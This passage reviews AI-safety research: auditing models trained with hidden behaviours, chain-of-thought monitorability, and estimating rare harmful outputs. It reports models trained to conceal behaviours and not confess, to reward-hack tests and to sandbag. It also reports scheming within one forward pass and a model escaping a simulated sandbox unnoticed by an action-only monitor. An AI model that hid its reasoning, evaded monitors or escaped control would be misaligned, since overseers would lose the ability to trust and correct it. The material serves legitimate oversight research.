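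### Scoring tools by what an auditor finds

*AuditBench* is closer to an actual use of interpretability. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They taught each model its behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right.

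With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many text openings, let the target model continue them outside the usual chat format, and passed the results to the investigator. White-box tools did less well. SAEs and the logit lens helped little, and steering the model toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models falsely reported faults.

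The comparison somewhat favored the best black-box tools. The investigator could give them a hint about what to look for, and a second language model would write new prompts to match. Three of the five white-box tools, including the SAEs, analyzed only the activations from 50 general prompts. Without the second language model, the same black-box techniques did no better than chat alone. Much of the advantage therefore came from this extra help, and a white-box tool with similar help might do better. All 56 models also had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a tool would lead an investigator to flag a harmless model.

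AuditBench also provides some of the clearest evidence that simpler tests can fail to predict a tool's practical usefulness. Running the full investigation is expensive, so while developing the tools, the researchers checked only whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behavior. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the investigator. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fit only the given test cases. The SAE revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. In other cases, the investigator barely used a tool or followed false leads.

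This gap may shrink as investigators improve, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model even then. White-box tools did sometimes help. For a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, an SAE raised the investigator's success rate from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16, but either of two black-box tools raised it to 15 in 16.

### Improving the score instead of the method

Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks to give the field clear targets, but it was aware that any fixed benchmark also gives researchers a reason to improve their scores in ways that don't help with the real goal. In its research area on finding features, it preferred not to fund small changes to existing methods that merely raise established scores.

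Noise makes the problem worse. In Chanin's audit, the same SAE averaged 0.094 on one version of TPP, with a standard deviation of 0.021 between repeated runs. If a team tests 20 new designs that are all as good as the old one, and the noise follows a bell curve, the best of them will typically score about 0.133. The team could then report an improvement of about 40% that is entirely due to noise, and others might build on the new design.

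Some benchmarks are designed to make it harder to fit a method to particular examples or to a single score, though a team can still tune its method to the known tasks. MIB keeps a private test set, which includes names that don't appear in the public data, and researchers have to submit their circuits for scoring. It also includes two tasks chosen because interpretability researchers had studied them little or not at all. SAEBench doesn't combine its metrics into one score, since the weights would be arbitrary.

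The harm is smaller when the target is worth reaching in its own right. If researchers compete to find hidden behaviors in AuditBench's models, some of what they learn should help with real audits. But a tool can still benefit from how the test models were made. Having the model continue raw text worked in over 80% of attempts on the models trained on documents, probably because it resembles their training. Half of the models are of this kind, so the overall success rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the other half. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

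## Externalized reasoning and more transparent architectures

With the methods covered so far, researchers start with a finished model and try to work out what it computes. In two of its research areas, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) instead wanted researchers to train models that are easier to understand. One area involves having the model do more of its reasoning in writing, and the other involves redesigning the network itself.

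### Moving the reasoning into text

A chain of thought can be accurate and still leave out a lot, because some of a model's reasoning happens inside the forward pass that produces each token. Open Philanthropy wanted ways to train much smaller models that put more of this reasoning into words. It found some hope in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's r1, which performed impressively with far fewer parameters than more conventional models. This suggested that some of their abilities had moved from the forward pass into the text. A smaller forward pass also has less room for hidden planning.

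Applicants had to propose a way to train a model that is very weak in a single forward pass but much stronger with a long chain of thought in natural language. The method had to widen this gap more than existing techniques do, since companies already have commercial reasons to build reasoning models. Applicants also had to say how much compute they would need to learn whether the method works at all, and how much to test whether it can compete with existing methods.

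To measure the gap, let $A(n)$ be a model's accuracy when it may write $n$ tokens of reasoning before it answers. The gap is

$$G(n)=A(n)-A(0).$$

The figures in this table are invented, for questions that a model can hardly ever answer by guessing.

| Model | No reasoning | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Gap at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reasoning model | 40% | 68% | 80% | 40 points |
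| Its commercial successor | 55% | 88% | 98% | 43 points |
| Proposed model | 5% | 55% | 78% | 73 points |

The proposed model is what Open Philanthropy was looking for. It does almost as well as the existing model when given enough tokens, but can do very little without them. The successor is worse for oversight than the existing model because it answers more than half of the questions with no visible reasoning, even though the gap between its scores with and without reasoning is slightly wider. The score without visible reasoning, in the first column, therefore matters more for safety than the gap.

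A low score in that column could also be misleading. A model that is able to answer correctly without writing first, but has learned to answer wrongly in that situation, would also score 5%. This is the sandbagging problem again, and a similar check should work. Researchers could briefly finetune the model on correct immediate answers and see whether its score jumps on unrelated questions.

*Multi-hop questions*, which require combining several facts, are a natural test. "In which country was the author of *Things Fall Apart* born?" has two hops, from the book to Chinua Achebe and from Achebe to Nigeria. To answer without writing anything down first, the model has to identify Achebe in one layer and look up his birthplace in a later one. If it identifies him only in layer 30 and stores birthplaces in layers 10 to 20, it can't look up his birthplace in the same forward pass. Writing down "Chinua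 Achebe" solves this, because the name becomes part of the input and the next pass starts again at the first layer. Each further hop requires more layers in a single pass but only another sentence in a chain of thought.

These questions also make it easy to separate reasoning from knowledge. Researchers can ask about each fact separately and count only the questions for which the model gets both right. But they have to rule out shortcuts, since many texts mention both *Things Fall Apart* and Nigeria. One solution is to train the model on made-up facts that never appear in the same document.

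According to the guide, when the request was published, models needed a chain of thought to reliably answer multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Open Philanthropy thought the ability to answer them without one might be a precursor to *scheming* (secretly working against the developer) within a single forward pass. For example, a model might combine the fact that a request looks like a safety test with the fact that developers retrain models that fail such tests. A monitor can read this reasoning if the model has to write it down.

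One suggested project was to have a frontier model insert reasoning into a training dataset before every token that is hard to predict, until no token takes much computation to predict. An extremely small model trained on this text might learn to reason in writing even if it could not otherwise produce a coherent paragraph. Another idea was to connect small models with narrow skills and have them exchange messages in natural language. A less ambitious project would cover only dangerous topics, by filtering the training data so that the model can't do the reasoning needed for scheming without writing it out.

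### Models now do more without writing it down

Five months after the call, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its coauthors came from most of the leading AI companies. That December, OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

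The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026). A year after OpenAI's report, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

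One of AISI's tests measures $A(0)$ almost directly, by having models answer mathematics problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model took.

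A problem at that level usually takes many dependent steps, so Astra can evidently do much more without written reasoning than combine two facts. The gap between performance with and without long reasoning may still have widened, because the best models also achieve far more with it than they did in early 2025. But they are no longer weak without it, and that weakness was the part of the criterion that matters most for oversight.

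Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes at OpenAI. They found that models reason better without a chain of thought if they started from a base model with lower *perplexity*. For a text of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect.

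This is bad news for externalized reasoning, because the whole purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. Every developer that builds a better base model will probably also strengthen the model's forward pass, even if it doesn't intend to. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the relationship and says all frontier companies should publish their own figures. The finding also supports Open Philanthropy's condition that projects go beyond what companies are already doing, since commercial progress on base models works against externalized reasoning.

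Wang and colleagues also measured *controllability*, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request. A model that can do this well might also be able to leave things out of its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuringly low controllability in 13 models, whose reasoning followed instructions such as "use only lowercase letters" between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised the rate only slightly.

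The two OpenAI studies differ on how reinforcement learning affects controllability. In the March study, a small open model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on text that other models wrote. The effect probably depends on the kind of training, so the March result was weak evidence that controllability would stay low. AISI has since found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. These tests all involve explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

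OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability in its documentation for Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and says its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

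Monitors that look only at actions are not an adequate substitute for monitors that also read reasoning. AISI asked models to try to leave simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. ifeng reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a prerelease with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Probes, which read a model's activations instead, could also be added.

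Some of the lost monitorability may be recoverable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output, measured by the mutual information between the two. This requires no labels and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to suit a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because training had compressed it. On models without this problem, it helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers. The method makes the written reasoning more useful but isn't designed to weaken the forward pass, so a model could write an informative chain of thought and still be able to solve the problem without one.

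### When the architecture adds hidden steps

Part of the dispute over Astra concerns its architecture. Two days before its release, The Information reported that Astra was a *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. In the two-hop example, a model that identifies Achebe in layer 30 could find his birthplace on its second pass through layers 10 to 20, without writing anything down.

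Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the longest chain of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The reply appears in Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, which translates Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) into Chinese and adds an introduction. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, doesn't think looping explains why Astra's reasoning has become shorter. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and needs to backtrack less. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

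That is a good explanation for shorter reasoning, but it doesn't explain AISI's result, in which the models wrote out no reasoning at all. Wang and colleagues found that architecture can matter, so looping plausibly contributed to Astra's change, though nobody has shown how much.

### A high bar for new designs

Open Philanthropy hoped that architectural changes could also make models *more* transparent, but it marked this area with a dagger and set a high bar for it, partly because the topic was more intellectually appealing than tractable.

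The main choice for applicants was how far to depart from existing models. A design close to frontier models is more likely to yield insights that transfer to them and to become competitive, but a very different design could be much easier to understand. Open Philanthropy would consider either, and it saw value in transparent models that serve only as stand-ins for more capable ones.

The suggested projects included designing architectures that prevent superposition, in which features overlap, and architectures made of separate modules with interpretable functions. Another was to reward a network for finishing its computation as early as possible, so that simple rules of thumb would end up in the first layers and the last layers would contain only computations that need many steps.

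Such projects could start with toy models, but to be eligible they eventually had to produce a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a research model with about 70 million parameters. Applicants had to state their compute budget, as they did for externalized reasoning, and investigate whether the new model was actually more interpretable. For a small change, they could apply the same established technique to the new model and a conventional one. For a larger change, they could look for behaviors that were easier to explain in the new model or, preferably, show that it helped with a practical application of interpretability. Open Philanthropy preferred, but did not require, an analysis of how much harder it would be to reach frontier capabilities with the new design.

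The guide warns that turning a component into natural language, a Boolean circuit or a Bayes net (a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another) is not significant progress by itself. The new form must also let people explain or predict something they couldn't before. One can describe any matrix multiplication in words: "take 0.3 times the first number, subtract 1.2 times the second, ..." For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the description would have almost 17 million such terms, and reading them wouldn't help anyone understand the layer better.

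This warning applies to one of the guide's own suggestions. Researchers would train a sparse autoencoder in the middle of a model, then replace all the earlier layers with questions to another language model, such as "Is this text about a legal dispute?" The autoencoder's decoder would turn the answers back into activations for the remaining layers. With 16,000 latents and one question per latent for each token, a text of 1,000 tokens would require 16 million questions. Open Philanthropy thought such projects would probably be too expensive and wanted only versions that solve this problem.

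### Training a transformer with almost no connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), published by OpenAI researchers in November 2025, nine months after the call, is a good test case. The researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They began with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

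To compare these models with ordinary dense ones, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well, freezing everything outside it at its average activation. At the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

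The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
3. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

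A circuit for closing lists led to a more impressive test. The circuit determines whether the model writes one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, one gives 0.1, and the model writes two closing brackets above 0.15. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly write only one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability. The explanation is more than a redescription because it predicted a new failure, even in other models.

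This is close to what the guide's criterion on interpretability calls for, since the researchers applied the same technique to both kinds of model at equal loss. The comparison probably favors the sparse model somewhat, though, because it counts connections between individual neurons and channels, while a dense model may represent a concept as a direction across many of them. The researchers also chose the three circuits by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. Even so, the parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simple account have another 1,217.

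A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as a dense model of the same ability, partly because computer chips multiply full blocks of numbers efficiently but gain little from scattered zeros. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

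They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, maps that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In the sparse model, they then changed the signal for a double quotation mark to that for a single one and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. If the method improves, researchers could train a sparse counterpart only for a narrow subject such as deception or refusal, which would take much less compute than explaining a whole model.

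A July 2026 paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tests whether one can explain what a single weight does. It covers two sparse models, OpenAI's and one trained on simple stories, and two dense models, one trained on simple stories and Pythia-70m as a control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed this test, far more than in the dense ones. Since the zeros need no explanation, a large share of a sparse model's parameters is accounted for. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The method could become useful for dense models if researchers find a better way to divide up the weights, as weight decomposition methods such as VPD aim to do.

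## White-box estimation of rare misbehavior

In the last of the eight areas, researchers try to estimate the probability that a model will do something terrible on an input from a given source. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) worried that a model might behave very badly only in situations that are hard to find in advance but arise naturally once people use it. Nobody can check every possible input, and even a search guided by gradients can miss the worst ones. Researchers might still be able to use the model's internals to estimate how likely a bad output is.

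Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, stated the problem formally. Let $M$ be a model, $D$ a probability distribution over its inputs, and $C$ a yes-or-no property that equals 1 if the output is bad. The task is to estimate

$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

when $p$ is too small to measure by running the model on random inputs.

Suppose $p$ is one in a million and a tester can run the model at most 65,536 times, the limit in Wu and Hilton's experiment. The expected number of bad outputs is 0.066, so about 94% of the time the tester sees none and estimates zero. If one turns up, the estimate is 1 in 65,536, which is 15 times too high. To get within about 10% of the truth, the tester needs around 100 bad outputs, which takes about 100 million runs.

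Such rare failures matter partly because a model that answers a billion requests a day would fail a thousand times a day at this rate. The rate can also rise after release. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request has three particular features, each of which independently appears in 1% of test inputs. It then fails on one test input in a million. But a customer whose requests always have two of the features will see failures in 1% of them, and an attacker can supply all three. Wu and Hilton's most worrying case is a model that looks for clues about whether it is still in training and behaves well only when they indicate that it is.

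This area has no eligibility criteria. Open Philanthropy preferred settings where brute-force sampling can establish the true probability, so that researchers can check their estimates. It also wanted better versions of activation extrapolation, especially ones that draw on interpretability research, such as work on how activations are distributed. It was also interested, though less so, in better importance sampling.

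### Importance sampling

A tester can draw inputs from a different distribution, one that makes the bad output common, and then correct for the change. If $P(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under $D$ and $Q(x)$ is its probability under the new distribution, then

$$p=\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,C(M(x))\right].$$

The fraction gives less weight to inputs that the new distribution makes more common.

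Suppose an input has three tokens, each drawn from 100 equally likely ones, and the model misbehaves on exactly one combination. Then $p$ is one in a million. If the tester suspects the right three tokens and makes each appear half the time, the combination turns up in one input out of eight, and its weight is $10^{-6}/0.125=8\times10^{-6}$. A thousand runs should produce about 125 bad outputs, which gives an estimate of $125\times 8\times10^{-6}/1000=10^{-6}$. The typical error is about 8%. Random sampling would need 140 million runs to match that accuracy.

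Now suppose the model also misbehaves on a second combination of three tokens, which the tester did not suspect. The true probability is now two in a million, but the new distribution produces the second combination only about once in eight million runs, so a single test will almost certainly still give an estimate of one in a million. The method is right on average because the second combination gets an enormous weight on the very rare occasions when it appears.

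Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing the new distribution. In both, the bad output is a target token, and the model always outputs the token with the highest *logit*, the score it gives each token before converting scores to probabilities.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes a token more common at a given position if the gradient suggests that it raises the target's logit there. It treats each position separately, so it can't represent a rule such as "the last two tokens must be the same". Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can, because it scores whole inputs:

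$$Q(x)\propto P(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

Here $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit, and a lower temperature $T$ concentrates the search on inputs where that logit is high. MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs, proposing one-token changes and accepting or rejecting each so that in the long run it visits inputs in proportion to $Q$.

Importance sampling can in principle work with only a model's inputs and outputs, but both of these versions need the model's weights because they compute gradients through the network.

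### Activation extrapolation

In activation extrapolation, the tester runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a probability distribution to the activations or logits, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the bad output. Unlike importance sampling, this method does not require finding inputs that cause the bad output.

The simplest version is Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). For each input, the tester records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then assumes the gaps follow a bell curve. If the mean is −9.5 and the standard deviation is 2, a gap of zero is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated probability of reaching it is about one in a million. The estimate depends heavily on the fit. If the standard deviation were 2.2, the probability would be nearly eight times as high. Wu and Hilton used a slightly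 more flexible formula and fitted its parameters to known probabilities.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption about the shape of the distribution:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activations just before the final step that turns them into logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and different directions are uncorrelated, a step called whitening.
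3. Find the shortest vector in this rescaled space that would make the model output the target, and take its direction.
4. Split each activation into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and report the share of the $n^2$ combinations that would produce the target.

For example, suppose the model outputs the target only if $a$ is unusually large and $b$ is unusually favorable, and each happens on one input in 1,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about 66 have a suitable $a$ and about 66 a suitable $b$, but probably none has both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives about 4.3 billion combinations, of which roughly 4,300 produce the target, or one in a million. The tester can count these without checking every combination. For any given $b$, the values of $a$ that produce the target form a single interval, and sorting the $a$ values makes it quick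 to count how many fall in it.

The calculation is correct only if $a$ and $b$ are independent. Whitening makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker property. If the two conditions coincide ten times as often as they would if independent, the true probability is one in 100,000 and QLD's estimate is a tenth of that.

QLD also works best if $a$ and $b$ contribute about equally to the output. With an equal split and bell-shaped distributions, it needs about $p^{-1/2}$ inputs, or 1,000 for a one-in-a-million event. If the output depends on $a$ alone, recombining doesn't help, and QLD needs a million inputs, as random sampling does. The choice of direction matters a lot because an equal split is hard to achieve when $a$ has one dimension and $b$ has all the others (511 in Wu and Hilton's models).

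### What Wu and Hilton found

They tested these methods on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. They used eight input distributions, with inputs of 21 to 34 tokens. Some distributions consisted of hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish words or fragments of Python code. In another, each input began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continued in random capitals and punctuation. In another, each input was a list like "A for American R for Return" that ended with a letter and the word "for". In all eight, the random tokens were independent of each other.

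To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They usually picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use roughly 65,536 model runs per target. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and settled the details before testing them on the other four, where the results were similar.

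If $\hat p$ is the estimate, its error is the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.40 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.70 for one that is ten times too low. Several methods often returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a simple formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. The table gives the average loss over all eight distributions. The constant is the single estimate that works best when used for every target. It stands in for random sampling, which would nearly always find nothing.

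| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and GLD was barely better than a constant estimate. MHIS overtook ITGIS in the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on interactions between tokens. None of the methods was accurate. Even the best average scores were about as bad as that of an estimate that is always ten times too high.

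Despite the equal budgets, importance sampling used more compute than QLD in the comparison. ITGIS and MHIS need gradients and new runs for every target, while QLD needs no gradients and reuses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets. Still, when Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but leveled off at a worse loss than importance sampling. An unequal split between $a$ and $b$ matters less as samples accumulate, so they attributed the worse loss to the assumption of independence.

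### The case for the losing method

Open Philanthropy knew this result and still preferred activation extrapolation, because extrapolation may keep working when a behavior is too rare, or its trigger too complicated, for any search to find. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

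Their second reason was that developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the bad output and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. But activation extrapolation could reduce the probability of failures that nobody has found an example of.

The SHA-256 example proves that search is not always necessary, but it is a favorable case because the assumption of randomness is correct. If a model has a hidden password, and the part of the network that recognizes it does nothing on ordinary inputs, then 65,536 ordinary activations may contain no trace of that part, and no distribution fitted to them will predict what it does. QLD can predict rare combinations of things that each happen fairly often, but predicting something that never happens in the sample would require information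 from the weights.

The benchmark gives little evidence that extrapolation copes better with complicated triggers. In the task with a list of letters and words, the right continuation depends on an earlier part of the list. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for this task, while QLD had 2.39, almost as bad as the 2.50 from predicting a constant.

Later work on the same benchmark evaluates extrapolation more favorably. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected that the adjustment formula requires the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, while QLD avoided zeros but produced estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with a new loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets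 the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

They also introduced a method that searches among activations instead of texts, which they call GA-AMLS. It fits a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to the activations, draws a set of activations from it, and keeps those closest to producing the target. It copies these, moves the copies around at random in a way that respects the fitted distribution, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round:

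$$\hat p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\hat p_k.$$

If half survive each time, 20 rounds are enough to reach one in a million.

When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the others on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate. Penalizing underestimates more may make more sense for a safety audit, but a method that does well because it overestimates is also likely to cause false alarms.

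So the 2024 ranking depended partly on the adjustment. I would not treat the new ranking as final either. A developer could fit an adjustment on outputs common enough to sample and hope that it holds for rarer ones, but nobody has shown how well that works. The ground truth is also imprecise for the rarest outputs. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits on average, which leaves an error of around 48% in the "true" probability. The activations that GA-AMLS finds also may not correspond to any text a user could type.

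Heavier tails seem to be important. In Parulekar and Liu's tuning runs, versions that assumed a bell curve typically had about five times the loss of versions with heavier tails. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) measured properties of whole generated texts and found strongly non-Gaussian distributions, with extreme values more likely than a bell curve implies. Open Philanthropy hoped this kind of insight about distributions would improve activation extrapolation, although this one came more from statistics than from interpretability.

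### Forecasting from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which presents the main black-box alternative, appeared in the same month as the request for proposals. Because a model can give different answers to the same query, each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the bad behavior. Even when every answer in a test looks safe, the test can show that some queries were more likely than others to produce the bad behavior.

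They found that the highest elicitation probability grows predictably with the number of queries. If $Q(n)$ is the level that one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. As an invented example, suppose one query in 100 reaches $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved with ten times as many queries, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for one query in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for one in 100,000. The worst of 1,000 test queries looks harmless, but the worst of 100,000 would succeed in one attempt out of ten.

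Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models from Anthropic, with up to 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries and so, like GLD, relied mainly on typical cases to predict extreme ones.

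Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes a single forward pass. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would elicit the behavior in more than half of its answers. The approach also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

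This method is much closer to practical use than the work on small transformers. The tester needs queries like those the model will receive, but not a formula for their distribution, and can look for almost any behavior that a judge can recognize. However, the method assumes the same mix of queries before and after release, so it addresses the problem of scale but not the problem of changed conditions. It can also miss the hidden password if no test query comes near it, because the ten most dangerous queries then contain no information about it.

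Nobody has yet tested this method and activation extrapolation on the same task. Open Philanthropy's rule about strong baselines, in its white-box applications area, would call for such a test.

### Better sampling from larger models

The forecasts require an elicitation probability for each query, and very low probabilities are hard to measure. Jones and colleagues suggested using importance sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this by steering the model toward harmful answers, sampling from the steered version and reweighting the results. This takes far fewer samples than random sampling. The weights are easy to compute because the original and steered models both assign an exact probability to every answer. Steering is a white-box technique, and here it improves sampling, the baseline that white-box estimation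 has to beat.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights instead of its activations. They tested this method on more than 300 rare events, some as unlikely as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the settings where they could best check its estimates, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling for the same compute.

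That work uses much larger models than four-layer transformers, and it covers sequences of tokens rather than a single token. But in both studies the randomness comes from sampling the model's outputs, not from varying the inputs. Their methods can estimate how often a known prompt will lead to misbehavior, but they don't identify unknown dangerous prompts, which were Open Philanthropy's main original concern.

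Some work addresses both at once. *SCARCE* (2026), from the University of Liverpool and the UK AI Security Institute, splits a rare event into a chain of more likely ones, much as GA-AMLS does. It applies this method to jailbreaks across a fleet of models, with an adjustable share of attackers among the users. The researchers could compare their estimates with ground truth from dense sampling only on a far simpler task, the misclassification of handwritten digits.

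### Beating sampling by reading the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the 2024 study, then turned to simpler networks and a more basic question. Its 2025 paper *Competing with sampling* proposed the *matching sampling principle*, the conjecture that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same compute. The algorithm must deduce the estimate from the network's structure, a requirement ARC has not formally defined.

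In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is $10^{-18}$. Random sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find one case, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

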